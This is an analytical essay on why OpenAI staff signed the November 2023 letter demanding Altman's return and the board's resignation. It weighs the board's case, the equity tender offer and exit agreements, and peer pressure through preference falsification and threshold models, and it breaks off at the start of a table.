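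A few hours later Sutskever announced his regret. He had voted for the firing and knew the evidence, so employees could reasonably have concluded that the evidence was weak and the directors had no real case. Murati's name at the top of the letter supported the same conclusion. It was wrong, because both of them stood by their criticisms of Altman when they testified years later. Sutskever had changed his mind only about the consequences of firing Altman, but hardly anyone at OpenAI could have known that on Monday morning. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* described employees staying up all night to debate what to do, many of them still unsure exactly why Altman had been fired.

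The letter's complaint about Murati's replacement looks much weaker now. Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Field reports that Murati also texted Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. The directors were therefore replacing someone who was trying to reverse their decision. In the same exchange, Murati, the letter's first signer, told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", so she had heard the case against him in person.

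### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner made her remark about the company's destruction in a meeting between the directors and the executive team, according to Sutskever's deposition. Other employees learned of it from executives who wanted Altman back, and most employees probably first read it in the letter, without the rest of the conversation.

The remark is hard to fault as an account of the directors' duties. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, summarized in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. Directors of an ordinary company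 would betray its shareholders if they let it collapse on principle. OpenAI's Charter and its agreements with investors also put the mission first.

There is also a practical argument for Toner's position. If the directors could never accept the company's collapse, anyone able to threaten a collapse could overrule them, and they could fire only a chief executive too unpopular to fight back. On this view, being willing to accept a collapse was the one thing that made the nonprofit board different from any other, and safety researchers had more reason than most to want directors who would remain willing.

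Staff still had good reasons to be appalled. The executives had warned that OpenAI would fail, and Toner's reply suggested that she had no plan to prevent it and didn't much mind. Murati came away with that impression and texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". A member of the Superalignment team who heard this could reasonably ask what would happen to the team's computing power and its work if the directors got their way.

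Toner's remark can mean that the end of OpenAI would serve the mission in some circumstances, or that it would have done so in November 2023. Sutskever accepted only the first claim. To defend the second, the directors needed to say where OpenAI's people and technology would go next. By Monday the likely destination was Microsoft, and the directors never explained to staff why that would be better for humanity. So a researcher could take the whole Charter seriously and still think Toner was wrong about the situation she was in.

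Toner was speaking under a great deal of pressure. At one meeting the executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the leadership team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. A few weeks later, Toner complained that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). It would be a mistake to read her blunt reply from that weekend as a considered plan to close the company.

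### What the directors had against Altman

In his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying, and he testified that he thought firing Altman was the right response. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

Toner gave her first long public account of the firing in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Each time, she said, he had an innocent-sounding explanation, but eventually the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

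At the 2026 trial she called it "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). That helps explain why Friday's notice contained so little detail. A long series of small deceptions is hard to sum up in a sentence, and any single example might have sounded petty.

McCauley was more specific. In deposition extracts published by Heath, in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed that each of these had contributed to the decision:

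- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He did not tell them about the unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India.
- He did not tell them that ChatGPT was about to be released.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
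- He said that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, from safety review, which was untrue.

Other witnesses supported some of this. Murati testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip review, and she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about hearing nothing before ChatGPT's release (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's. Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

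Shear's statement can be literally true, though it looks odd given that four of the six items concern safety reviews or safety expertise on the board. The directors fired Altman because they could not rely on what he told them, including about safety, and not because they thought a particular model was too dangerous to release. Toner has also denied that a technical advance frightened them. To a safety researcher, being unable to rely on the chief executive's word is a very serious complaint, since safety reviews are of little use if he misreports the results. Schizer made much the same point at the trial, testifying that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was needed, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

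The dispute over board seats might have interested safety staff even more. The directors had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who all work on AI risk. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock over adding anyone like them, and that his own candidates generally came from commercial startups.

Toner and McCauley also had doubts about the two men whom the signers wanted as independent directors. According to Toner, Altman had proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while still expecting him to rejoin the board, and dropped the idea only when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. McCauley questioned whether Bret Taylor could be impartial about Altman, and recalled that Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. Sutskever, however, testified that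 he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence. The signers knew none of this, and some of them were asking for better oversight of Altman while proposing people whom the old directors thought too close to him.

### Why they acted secretly and fast

Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He also thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

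The directors also had reason to hurry. They had four of the six votes, could not lose one, and might not have kept that majority until Christmas. Sutskever had waited to act until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By Toner's account, Altman had already tried to push out two of the four. In April 2023 he told the board that D'Angelo should leave over a conflict of interest. The directors had agreed that the test for a conflict was whether a member's company trained its own advanced models, and D'Angelo's did not. In October Altman turned against Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he too found her article close to "obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he had supported removing her.

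None of this explains why the directors kept quiet after the firing, when Altman already knew. They may have been protecting Murati, the interim chief executive, since publishing her screenshots would have exposed her as a source. They seem to have hoped that she would speak up herself. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered.

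But the directors could have explained the firing without Murati's screenshots. They knew firsthand about the fight over board seats and how they had learned about ChatGPT. They also knew that Altman had not told them he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund while he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. They could have put all of that in a one-page statement on Friday afternoon without naming any employee. Secrecy was justified before the firing but not afterwards, and staff had reason to stop trusting the directors over it.

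### What Sutskever conceded

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said the process had been "rushed" and that he thought this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

He had also left many of his claims unchecked. He had written that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, though Altman's alleged lie was about what Kwon thought. By 2025 he no longer claimed to know whether the model had gone through review. His memo suggested that the directors talk to several people, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him,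 and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

If the directors had handed over the memo on Monday, employees would have found that a good deal of it was hearsay, much of it from Mira Murati, whose name headed the letter. The allegations could still be true, and Murati's 2026 testimony directly supported the one about Turbo. But the signers were right to suspect that the directors had not investigated properly, though they couldn't have known how inadequate the investigation was.

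Sutskever also described that weekend's merger talks with Anthropic, though he did not know which side had started them. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who helped found Anthropic, joined a call with the directors and raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further. Sutskever remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was, and Toner as the most supportive.

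Toner disputes this. In a public reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she denied bringing about the call and disagreed that the other directors had favored a merger. She testified that a merger was an option worth considering, which falls between support and rejection. The two recollections conflict, so we can't tell from them how seriously the directors took the idea.

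Many employees would have seen the merger talks as confirming the worst reading of Toner's remark, that the directors would rather hand OpenAI to a rival than take Altman back. A safety researcher might instead have seen a merger as one of the few ways that ending OpenAI could serve its mission.

### If the directors had published their reasons

Murati had heard all the reasons and Sutskever had written many of them down, yet both signed the letter. This is the best evidence that publishing the reasons would not have saved the board. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust, as Robertson and colleagues reported. Publishing the reasons would not have eased Campbell's fear of a mass move to Microsoft either, since proof that Altman had misled the directors would not have made the staff less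 likely to go.

The timing would have mattered a great deal, though. On Friday afternoon there was no letter and no offer from Microsoft. A short list of incidents, most of them about safety oversight, would have given the Preparedness and Superalignment teams specific questions to ask Altman before their colleagues had chosen sides. He would have disputed the list, and might have won some of the arguments because the directors had checked so little. But the alignment researchers who were slow to sign on Monday would have had a reason to hold out or to ask for an investigation first. By Monday morning the same list would probably have changed few minds outside those teams and would have looked like a desperate defense.

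Distrust of the board was a good reason to demand that the directors resign, but it doesn't explain why the signers also wanted Altman reinstated before anyone had looked into why the board fired him. A researcher who cared mainly about honest oversight should have wanted that inquiry to come first.

Altman and Taylor announced that the new board had hired two WilmerHale lawyers in December 2023 to review the events. The review concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI did not release a written report. Employees who had signed because the old directors would not show them written evidence did not see the new board's evidence either.

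## The case that money decided it

Employees who had lost faith in the directors still had to decide whether to ask for Altman back, and money was an obvious reason to do so. When the board fired him, OpenAI's staff were about two weeks from the deadline to sell part of their holdings in the company at roughly three times the previous price. The firing put that sale in doubt, and his return allowed it to go ahead.

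### Salaries and profit units

Base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Business Insider reporting that Sohail summarizes in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. Some employees had much more. On those figures, a typical package was worth about $800,000 a year, more than 60% of it in equity.

OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), where most technology companies give shares or stock options. A PPU is a right to a share of the company's future profits. Raines sets out the terms in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, drawing partly on the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. The units vested (became the employee's own) evenly over four years. Unlike with stock options, employees did not have to buy them. Earnings from the units were capped, as were those of OpenAI's investors, and the units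 would pay nothing if the company never made a profit.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI was still far from profit and on course to lose as much as $5 billion that year. Employees who wanted money from their units sooner had to sell them to someone who expected profits later. In practice, they had to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by OpenAI in which outside investors bought units from employees at a single price. OpenAI decided who could take part and how much they could sell. It also used the latest tender price to tell job candidates what their packages were worth. An employee could therefore own units worth several million dollars on paper but have no way to turn them into cash until OpenAI held another sale.

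### The Thrive sale

OpenAI had completed one of these sales earlier in 2023. The Information reported at the time that the price valued the company at about $27 billion. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2024) puts the figure at around $29 billion and names the buyers as Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and K2 Global.

*ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) reports that by October OpenAI was negotiating another share sale at a valuation of $86 billion. The company was on track for $1 billion in annual revenue, so the proposed valuation was 86 times a year's sales. A valuation that high depends mostly on what the staff will build next, so it was bound to be sensitive to news that they might leave.

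Thrive, a venture capital firm run by Josh Kushner, led the new sale. The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees or existing investors. Some former employees also planned to sell. The offer was already open when the board fired Altman, and it was due to close at the start of December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

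By Saturday 18 November, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the outlet reported in an update that the sale now "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. So about a day after the firing, anyone at OpenAI who followed the news could see that the price of their units depended on whether Altman returned. The talks failed on Sunday night, and employees were signing the letter within hours.

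The sale went ahead after Altman returned. On 1 December, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that employees had an extra month to decide whether to take part. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that investors wanted to buy more shares than were available. The crisis delayed the sale by a couple of months but did not lower the price. The deal closed in February 2024 at the full $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

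### What one employee might have lost

A made-up example gives a sense of the sums. Suppose an employee received PPUs worth $2 million at the $27 billion valuation, and half of them had vested by November 2023. If the number of units in existence stayed the same, their value would rise in line with the valuation:

$2 million × 86 / 27 ≈ $6.4 million

| Hypothetical employee | Vested half | Unvested half | Total |
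|---|---|---|---|
| At the previous valuation ($27 billion) | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| At the Thrive valuation ($86 billion) | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $6.4 million |
| If OpenAI collapsed | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With Reuters' figure of $29 billion as the starting point, the total at the Thrive price would be $5.9 million. Either way, the difference between the sale going through and the company collapsing was about $6 million, or about twenty years of base salary.

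The example ignores tax, the ceiling on returns and dilution. OpenAI was hiring quickly and handing out new units, and if the number of units had grown by 10% between the two sales, the $6.4 million would be $5.8 million. Units of this general type also often pay out only once the company's profits pass a certain level. The dates are also slightly off. An employee with half their units vested had been there for two years, so they would have received them in 2021, before the $27 billion sale and probably at a lower price, which would make their gain larger.

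Limits on selling matter more. If Thrive's group bought $1 billion of stock, all of it from the 770 current employees, they would receive an average of $1.3 million each, well short of the $3.2 million that the hypothetical employee had vested. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that each person could sell up to $10 million of stock in OpenAI's next sale, at the end of 2024.

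Many of the signers could have sold little or nothing in December. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of the earlier sale, so at least 370 of the 770 had joined since. Their units vested at 25% a year, so they had hardly any vested. OpenAI limited its 2024 sale to people who had received their units more than two years earlier, and Fortune (2025) reported a two-year service requirement for the following year's sale. If OpenAI already had such a rule in 2023, nearly half the company could not have taken part. New recruits still had a lot to lose on paper, because OpenAI had priced their packages at the old valuation and those packages were about to triple in value. A researcher who joined the Superalignment team when it formed in July 2023 would have been in this position.

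### "Sort of a bluff"

After Altman's return, Business Insider interviewed current and former employees for *OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft*. A former employee still in touch with people at the company said the threat to leave "was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they thought the slowest of the big technology companies. Another, explaining why employees wanted Altman back, called him "not the best CEO" but said they had millions of dollars at stake.

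Microsoft had verbally promised to match everybody's pay, but nobody had a contract. One employee told Business Insider that Microsoft was unlikely to make up the equity they would lose by leaving. The Thrive sale would have fallen through as well.

This is weak evidence about 770 people. It comes from a few unnamed sources in one article, and nothing in their remarks suggests that any of them worked on safety. The person who called the threat a bluff had already left OpenAI, so they were describing other people's intentions. People also like to describe a threat as a clever tactic once it has worked. The remark about Altman is more convincing because it doesn't flatter the person who made it. It shows that at least one employee thought this way, and others probably did too.

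The doubts about Microsoft were reasonable at the time, though the company was planning to be more generous than staff could have known. During the crisis SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote that the board had thrown away a chance of "generational wealth" for much of the team. It guessed that Microsoft would swap the "now worthless PPUs" of key employees for its own equity, in packages of more than $10 million for people with several years at OpenAI. Court documents later gave the guess some support. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, GeekWire reported.

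Divided equally among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each. The real division would have been very unequal, but the figure suggests that Microsoft was prepared to pay more than the hypothetical employee stood to lose. But GeekWire mentions only unvested equity. If Microsoft had replaced only that, the employee would still have lost $3.2 million in vested equity, some of which they had been about to sell.

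An employee with only a verbal promise from Microsoft therefore had a strong financial reason to prefer OpenAI, though a signed contract might have removed most of that reason. That fits the claim that many signers did not want to leave. It doesn't prove they would have stayed if the board had refused, and by Toner's account the directors took the threat to leave seriously. It also complicates Campbell's explanation, because if Business Insider's sources were right, most of the colleagues she feared losing to Microsoft hoped not to go there.

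### What a signature was worth

Safety researchers had the same kind of financial interest as everyone else at OpenAI. Achiam disclosed his when he defended Altman that week, and Kokotajlo later had to decide whether to risk his own equity. People who worried about AI risk were unlikely to be indifferent to $6 million, and some may have wanted the 2023 sale to go through so they could give most of the money away. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, about 600 people sold stock, roughly 75 of them up to the $30 million limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Several put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity.

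But employees who wanted Altman back for the money had little financial reason to sign the letter themselves. When the Thrive deal closed at $86 billion, a non-signer's units were worth exactly as much as a signer's. For someone interested only in money, the only reason to sign was to make the board more likely to give in, and one name among 700 can't have made much difference.

Suppose an extra signature improved the odds of Altman's return by 1 in 10,000, which seems generous for anyone who signed after the first few hundred. To the hypothetical employee with $6.4 million at stake, that was worth:

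$6.4 million × 1/10,000 = $640

This is about four hours' pay on a base salary of $300,000. That is enough reason to sign for someone who agreed with the letter, or didn't care much either way, and expected no trouble from signing. But it is a very poor reason for someone who thought the letter was wrong, such as a safety researcher who believed that Altman had misled the board about safety reviews.

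The calculation changes completely if refusing to sign was dangerous. Suppose a non-signer thought that Altman would probably come back, and that being off the list raised their chance of losing their job by one percentage point. An employee who leaves loses their unvested units, which in the example were worth $3.2 million:

$3.2 million × 1/100 = $32,000

That is 50 times the $640, even though the risk is very small. Both probabilities are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. One signature had a tiny effect on the board, but withholding it might have mattered more to a researcher's career. Money could therefore have been a strong reason to sign, but mainly for people who already felt some pressure.

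Money might also have influenced the signers in a way that no calculation would detect. People find an argument more persuasive when they would profit from its being true. A researcher who signed to stop the safety work from moving to Microsoft may have been sincere and still have examined that reason less closely than if acting on it had cost them $6 million. Sworn testimony can't settle this, because the researchers themselves wouldn't know whether the money had swayed them.

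One small piece of evidence suggests that money wasn't the whole story. If pay had decided everything, alignment researchers should have signed about as readily as their colleagues, since they were in line for the same sale. Yet the automated interpretability paper lists four people whose names were missing from the 702-name copy of the letter, and its team seems to have been slower to sign than the rest of the company. The group is too small to prove much, but those four apparently didn't rush to protect their units.

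### The exit agreements

OpenAI also kept control over units that had already vested. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize OpenAI, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of Piper's report that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

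Altman replied on X that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, in which he admitted that the exit documents contained a provision about canceling equity and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives. Some departing employees had a week to sign or give up their equity. Chief executives sign many documents, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his claim that he didn't know harder to accept.

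His reply also left out OpenAI's other form of control. Employees could sell their units only in tender offers, so OpenAI could make vested units nearly useless, without canceling them, by keeping the owner out of the sales. Goldman reports that in earlier sales OpenAI made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who had gone to competitors. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that it had changed the policy so that current and former employees could take part equally. But in the sale at the end of that year, if too many people wanted to sell, current employees still came first, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

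The signers were threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which OpenAI could plausibly have treated as a competitor. Under these terms, carrying out the threat would have put their vested units at risk as well as their unvested ones. That might not have worried them much, since a company that had just lost almost all its staff would have been worth little and had few people left to enforce the terms.

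The terms were a bigger problem for a safety researcher who did not want Altman back and was thinking of leaving if he returned, when the units would again be worth a great deal. The researcher in the hypothetical case would have given up $3.2 million in unvested units by resigning, and would have had to promise lifelong silence to be sure of keeping the other $3.2 million. Resigning to warn the public could therefore have cost them the full $6.4 million. Anyone who understood this had good reason to stay at OpenAI and on decent terms with whoever ran it.

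Most employees probably did not understand the exit terms. Outsiders who discussed Piper's reporting in 2024 pointed out that the original paperwork made vested units conditional on signing a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. That phrase usually means a routine waiver of legal claims, so even an employee who read the contract carefully might not have expected what the full agreement contained. Employees would see that agreement only when they left, and colleagues who had already signed one were not allowed to mention it. A few people may have heard about it privately, but there is no evidence that anyone was thinking about the exit terms on the night of 19 November, and they are a weak explanation for the signatures.

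The exit agreements matter more for interpreting what former employees said afterwards. Anyone who left OpenAI in the six months after the crisis and signed the standard agreement had reason to think that criticizing the company could cost them millions. A safety researcher who regretted signing the letter, or who had refused and wanted to explain why, would have risked that money by speaking publicly. The lack of public dissent from former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were happy with the outcome.

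## Loyalty to Altman and colleagues, or pressure to sign

OpenAI's employees were backing Altman in public before the letter existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he wrote "i love the openai team so much" on X the day after the firing, and that Brockman and Murati replied with hearts. SemiAnalysis called that Saturday "the night of a hundred hearts" and wrote that most of the staff publicly supported Altman and Brockman. A hundred people would have been only 13% of the company, but anyone at OpenAI who opened X that night could see colleagues siding with Altman.

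Some people presumably posted hearts because they admired Altman, and others because their boss had just posted one. Outsiders couldn't tell these motives apart, for either the hearts or the signatures. The same person could also have felt both loyalty and pressure.

### Support for Altman before the letter

Loyalty is easiest to see in what people did before the letter existed. Madry, Pachocki and Sidor resigned on Friday, before there was a job offer from Microsoft. Brockman tagged all three on X when he promised to "build something new", according to Gulf News. Madry was on leave from a professorship at MIT, so he was risking less than most people who quit a job in protest. But he ran OpenAI's risk evaluation group, so a board worried about safety might have hoped for his support, and he resigned without waiting a few days for an explanation.

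The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that dozens more employees told colleagues on Sunday night that they were quitting. Sutskever had just told staff that Altman would not return. The news that Microsoft was hiring came only around midnight, so at least some of these people were ready to leave, or to say they would, without knowing where they would go. They were still a small minority, since even 90 people would have been only 12% of the company.

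That night dozens of employees also posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* treated the posts as a signal that they were willing to join Altman. CBS News described a flurry of them around the time the letter came out, including one from Murati. The slogan doesn't mention Altman, so a safety researcher could have posted it out of affection for colleagues, whom they stood to lose if the company broke up. But Altman replied to many of the posts with a heart, so he had evidently noticed who was writing them.

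In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalls people "just streaming out of the office". Employees canceled their Thanksgiving plans and packed into backyards around the Bay Area, where they gave speeches about what to do next. Brockman was one of the two men they wanted back, so he was likely to remember this fondly, but his account fits what others reported at the time. Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had been a popular chief executive and that employees were shocked to learn of his firing from the public announcement.

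The safety researchers at OpenAI in 2023 had also chosen to work for Altman, or to go on working for him. Some of the people who trusted him least had already left, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with several colleagues after leaving in 2020. According to a 2026 magazine investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Anyone on the safety teams who felt that strongly had had three years to leave too. So even without any pressure to sign, we should expect the researchers who remained to think better of Altman than many of their counterparts elsewhere did.

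### Chelsea Voss and Geoffrey Irving

Chelsea Voss defended Altman and Brockman on X on the Tuesday afternoon, a few hours before OpenAI announced Altman's return. Voss had joined OpenAI in 2019 as an engineer working directly on alignment, and wrote that in the four years since, the two men had "earned my trust, over and over and over again". She also described an early job, when she was a young member of the rationalist community, which is interested in careful reasoning and often in the dangers of AI. A colleague in effective altruism had gently reminded her to listen to people outside their circle, and she thought OpenAI's leaders were good at this. Voss therefore sided with Altman even though she knew the community that Toner and McCauley had ties to.

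Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who had hired Voss to the alignment team and had since moved to Google DeepMind, took the opposite view. He wrote on X on the Monday that after two years of working for Altman, he started from a strong presumption against him. Irving said Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions, and had been deceptive and manipulative toward others, including close friends of Irving's.

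Voss and Irving could both be right. If Altman treated some people well and others badly, Voss could have had four good years at OpenAI without seeing what Irving's friends saw. Irving's experience was mostly pleasant too, but he gave more weight to the lies and to what had happened to other people.

Irving worked for a competitor and no longer had to care what Altman thought of him. Voss still worked at OpenAI, and one of the first replies to her posts was a jibe about the value of her PPUs. Her remark that she felt safe expressing herself to leadership is weak evidence about everyone else, because an employee who didn't feel safe could hardly have posted about it. But there is no reason to doubt she meant it, since she wrote several paragraphs about her career when posting a heart would have been enough to avoid trouble.

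### How the letter went round

It isn't publicly clear who wrote the letter. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023), then Fortune's editor-in-chief, wrote on the Monday morning that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it. She did not name the firm or explain how she knew, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim since. It is plausible because the firms had put hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI and, as she pointed out, could have lost all of it without Altman. If she was right, an outside investor helped choose the demands, which might be one reason the signers asked for Altman back as well as for a new board. It wouldn't tell us much about why a researcher signed, since few employees are likely to have known about the firm's involvement.

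The letter gathered signatures quickly. It mentions Microsoft's offer, so nobody can have signed the final text before news of the offer broke just after midnight. By 6:49 a.m. it had around 500 signatures, an average of more than one a minute. Brockman said so many people were signing that Google Docs temporarily crashed.

The letter collected 500 signatures early in the morning, so many employees must have been awake and talking to one another, and others must have had a call or a message. A researcher who signed at three in the morning had very little time to think about the wording and was probably hearing mostly from colleagues who had already made up their minds.

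The names were also visible, and the organizers had a good reason for showing them: the directors were more likely to believe a threat to quit if they could see who was making it. A secret ballot would have measured opinion better but been a much weaker threat. However, visible names also let anyone with a staff directory work out who had not signed. No one stood out when the letter had 505 names and about 265 people were missing, but non-signers were easier to notice when it had 747 names and only 23 were missing.

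Senior executives' names came first on the letter, and many safety researchers ultimately reported to one of them, Murati. When they opened the letter, they could see that she had signed it.

Colleagues pleaded with some hesitant employees in calls and messages. The Irish Times reported that staff increasingly pressured Sutskever to switch sides before he did. Brockman's wife, Anna, begged him at the office to reconsider, telling him he was a good person and could fix this. He had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding four years earlier. It is hard to say whether a plea like Anna's works through pressure or through loyalty to old friends.

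### Reports of fear

Toner has given the most direct account of fear among the staff. On The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that people were very scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. When some employees began calling for his return, she said, those with "terrible experiences" of him found it hard to object because they feared he would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power.

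Toner also said that people inside the company were presenting the choice as either Altman's immediate return, with no accountability and a new board of his choosing, or OpenAI's destruction. She said these were never the only options, and the eventual agreement was neither of them. But she understood why the prospect of destruction led many people to fall in line. Some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, she said, while others loved their team, cared about the work or didn't want to lose their jobs.

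Toner had just lost a fight with Altman, and it was convenient for her to think that the staff who opposed her were frightened. She didn't name any of them or mention anyone who worked on safety. But she had some basis for her claim. In October 2023, two executives had told the board about experiences with Altman that they hadn't felt comfortable sharing before, and had used the phrase "psychological abuse". According to Toner, they later tried to play down what they had said. She also cited love for the team as well as fear, which she probably wouldn't have done if she were only trying to excuse her defeat.

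McCauley testified that the board had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonest behavior, in what she called a "toxic culture", according to Piedmont Exedra. If Altman and Brockman did phone employees about an "evil coup", as the directors heard, the calls came from men who might soon be those employees' bosses again. Even a sincere request for help can be very hard to refuse in that situation.

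Some employees told Business Insider anonymously that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Sohail's summary. Aschenbrenner is the only safety researcher known to have described pressure under his own name, and he refused to sign, partly because he objected to the text. His remark establishes only that there was some pressure, which could have been anything from a friend's disappointment to a manager's warning.

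According to one person who knew of the conversation, Altman warned Murati during the crisis that people on his side were "going all out" to dig up damaging material about her and his other opponents. Altman does not recall saying this. The investigation that Mowshowitz quotes describes a call to Murati from Josh Kushner, the head of Thrive, after she left OpenAI to found her own company. Kushner reportedly told her he was "concerned about" her reputation and that former colleagues now saw her as an "enemy". His representative said the account lacked full context, and Altman said he was unaware of the call.

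The Kushner call came too late to explain why Murati signed. But if the earlier conversation happened as described, Murati, the first person on the list, had a personal reason to be seen on Altman's side. Ordinary employees would have known only that Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday and replaced on Sunday night, wanted Altman back.

### Ten people and a petition

Toner was describing what the economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls preference falsification. This is when people publicly state a preference that differs from their private one because of the rewards or penalties they expect. Kuran argues that people deciding what to say in public weigh how much their words will change the outcome, how others will treat them in response, and how much dishonesty bothers them.

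When 700 people have signed a letter, one more name changes the outcome very little. Someone who disagrees with it is therefore mostly weighing the discomfort of standing out against the discomfort of signing something they don't believe. Suppose that a researcher would lose 6 points of self-respect by signing against their own judgment, and that pressure on those who haven't signed rises by 1 point for every tenth of the company that has. The researcher holds out when half the company has signed, and gives in once the share passes 60%.

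A researcher who signed the letter while privately hoping the board would hold out was engaging in preference falsification. Disliking Altman and signing anyway is not enough to qualify. Campbell and Sutskever both had doubts about him, but they testified that they wanted him back because they feared what would happen to OpenAI otherwise. If that was their view, their signatures honestly reflected what they wanted.

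In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how people with different thresholds can influence one another. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of a hundred people who might riot, but the idea applies equally well to ten people deciding whether to sign a petition.

Suppose ten people would each sign the letter once a certain number of others had, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first. The person with a threshold of 1 then sees one name and signs, which makes two names, enough for the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have signed.

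If the second person were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first person would still sign. Nobody else would, because everyone else needs to see at least two names and there would be only one.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
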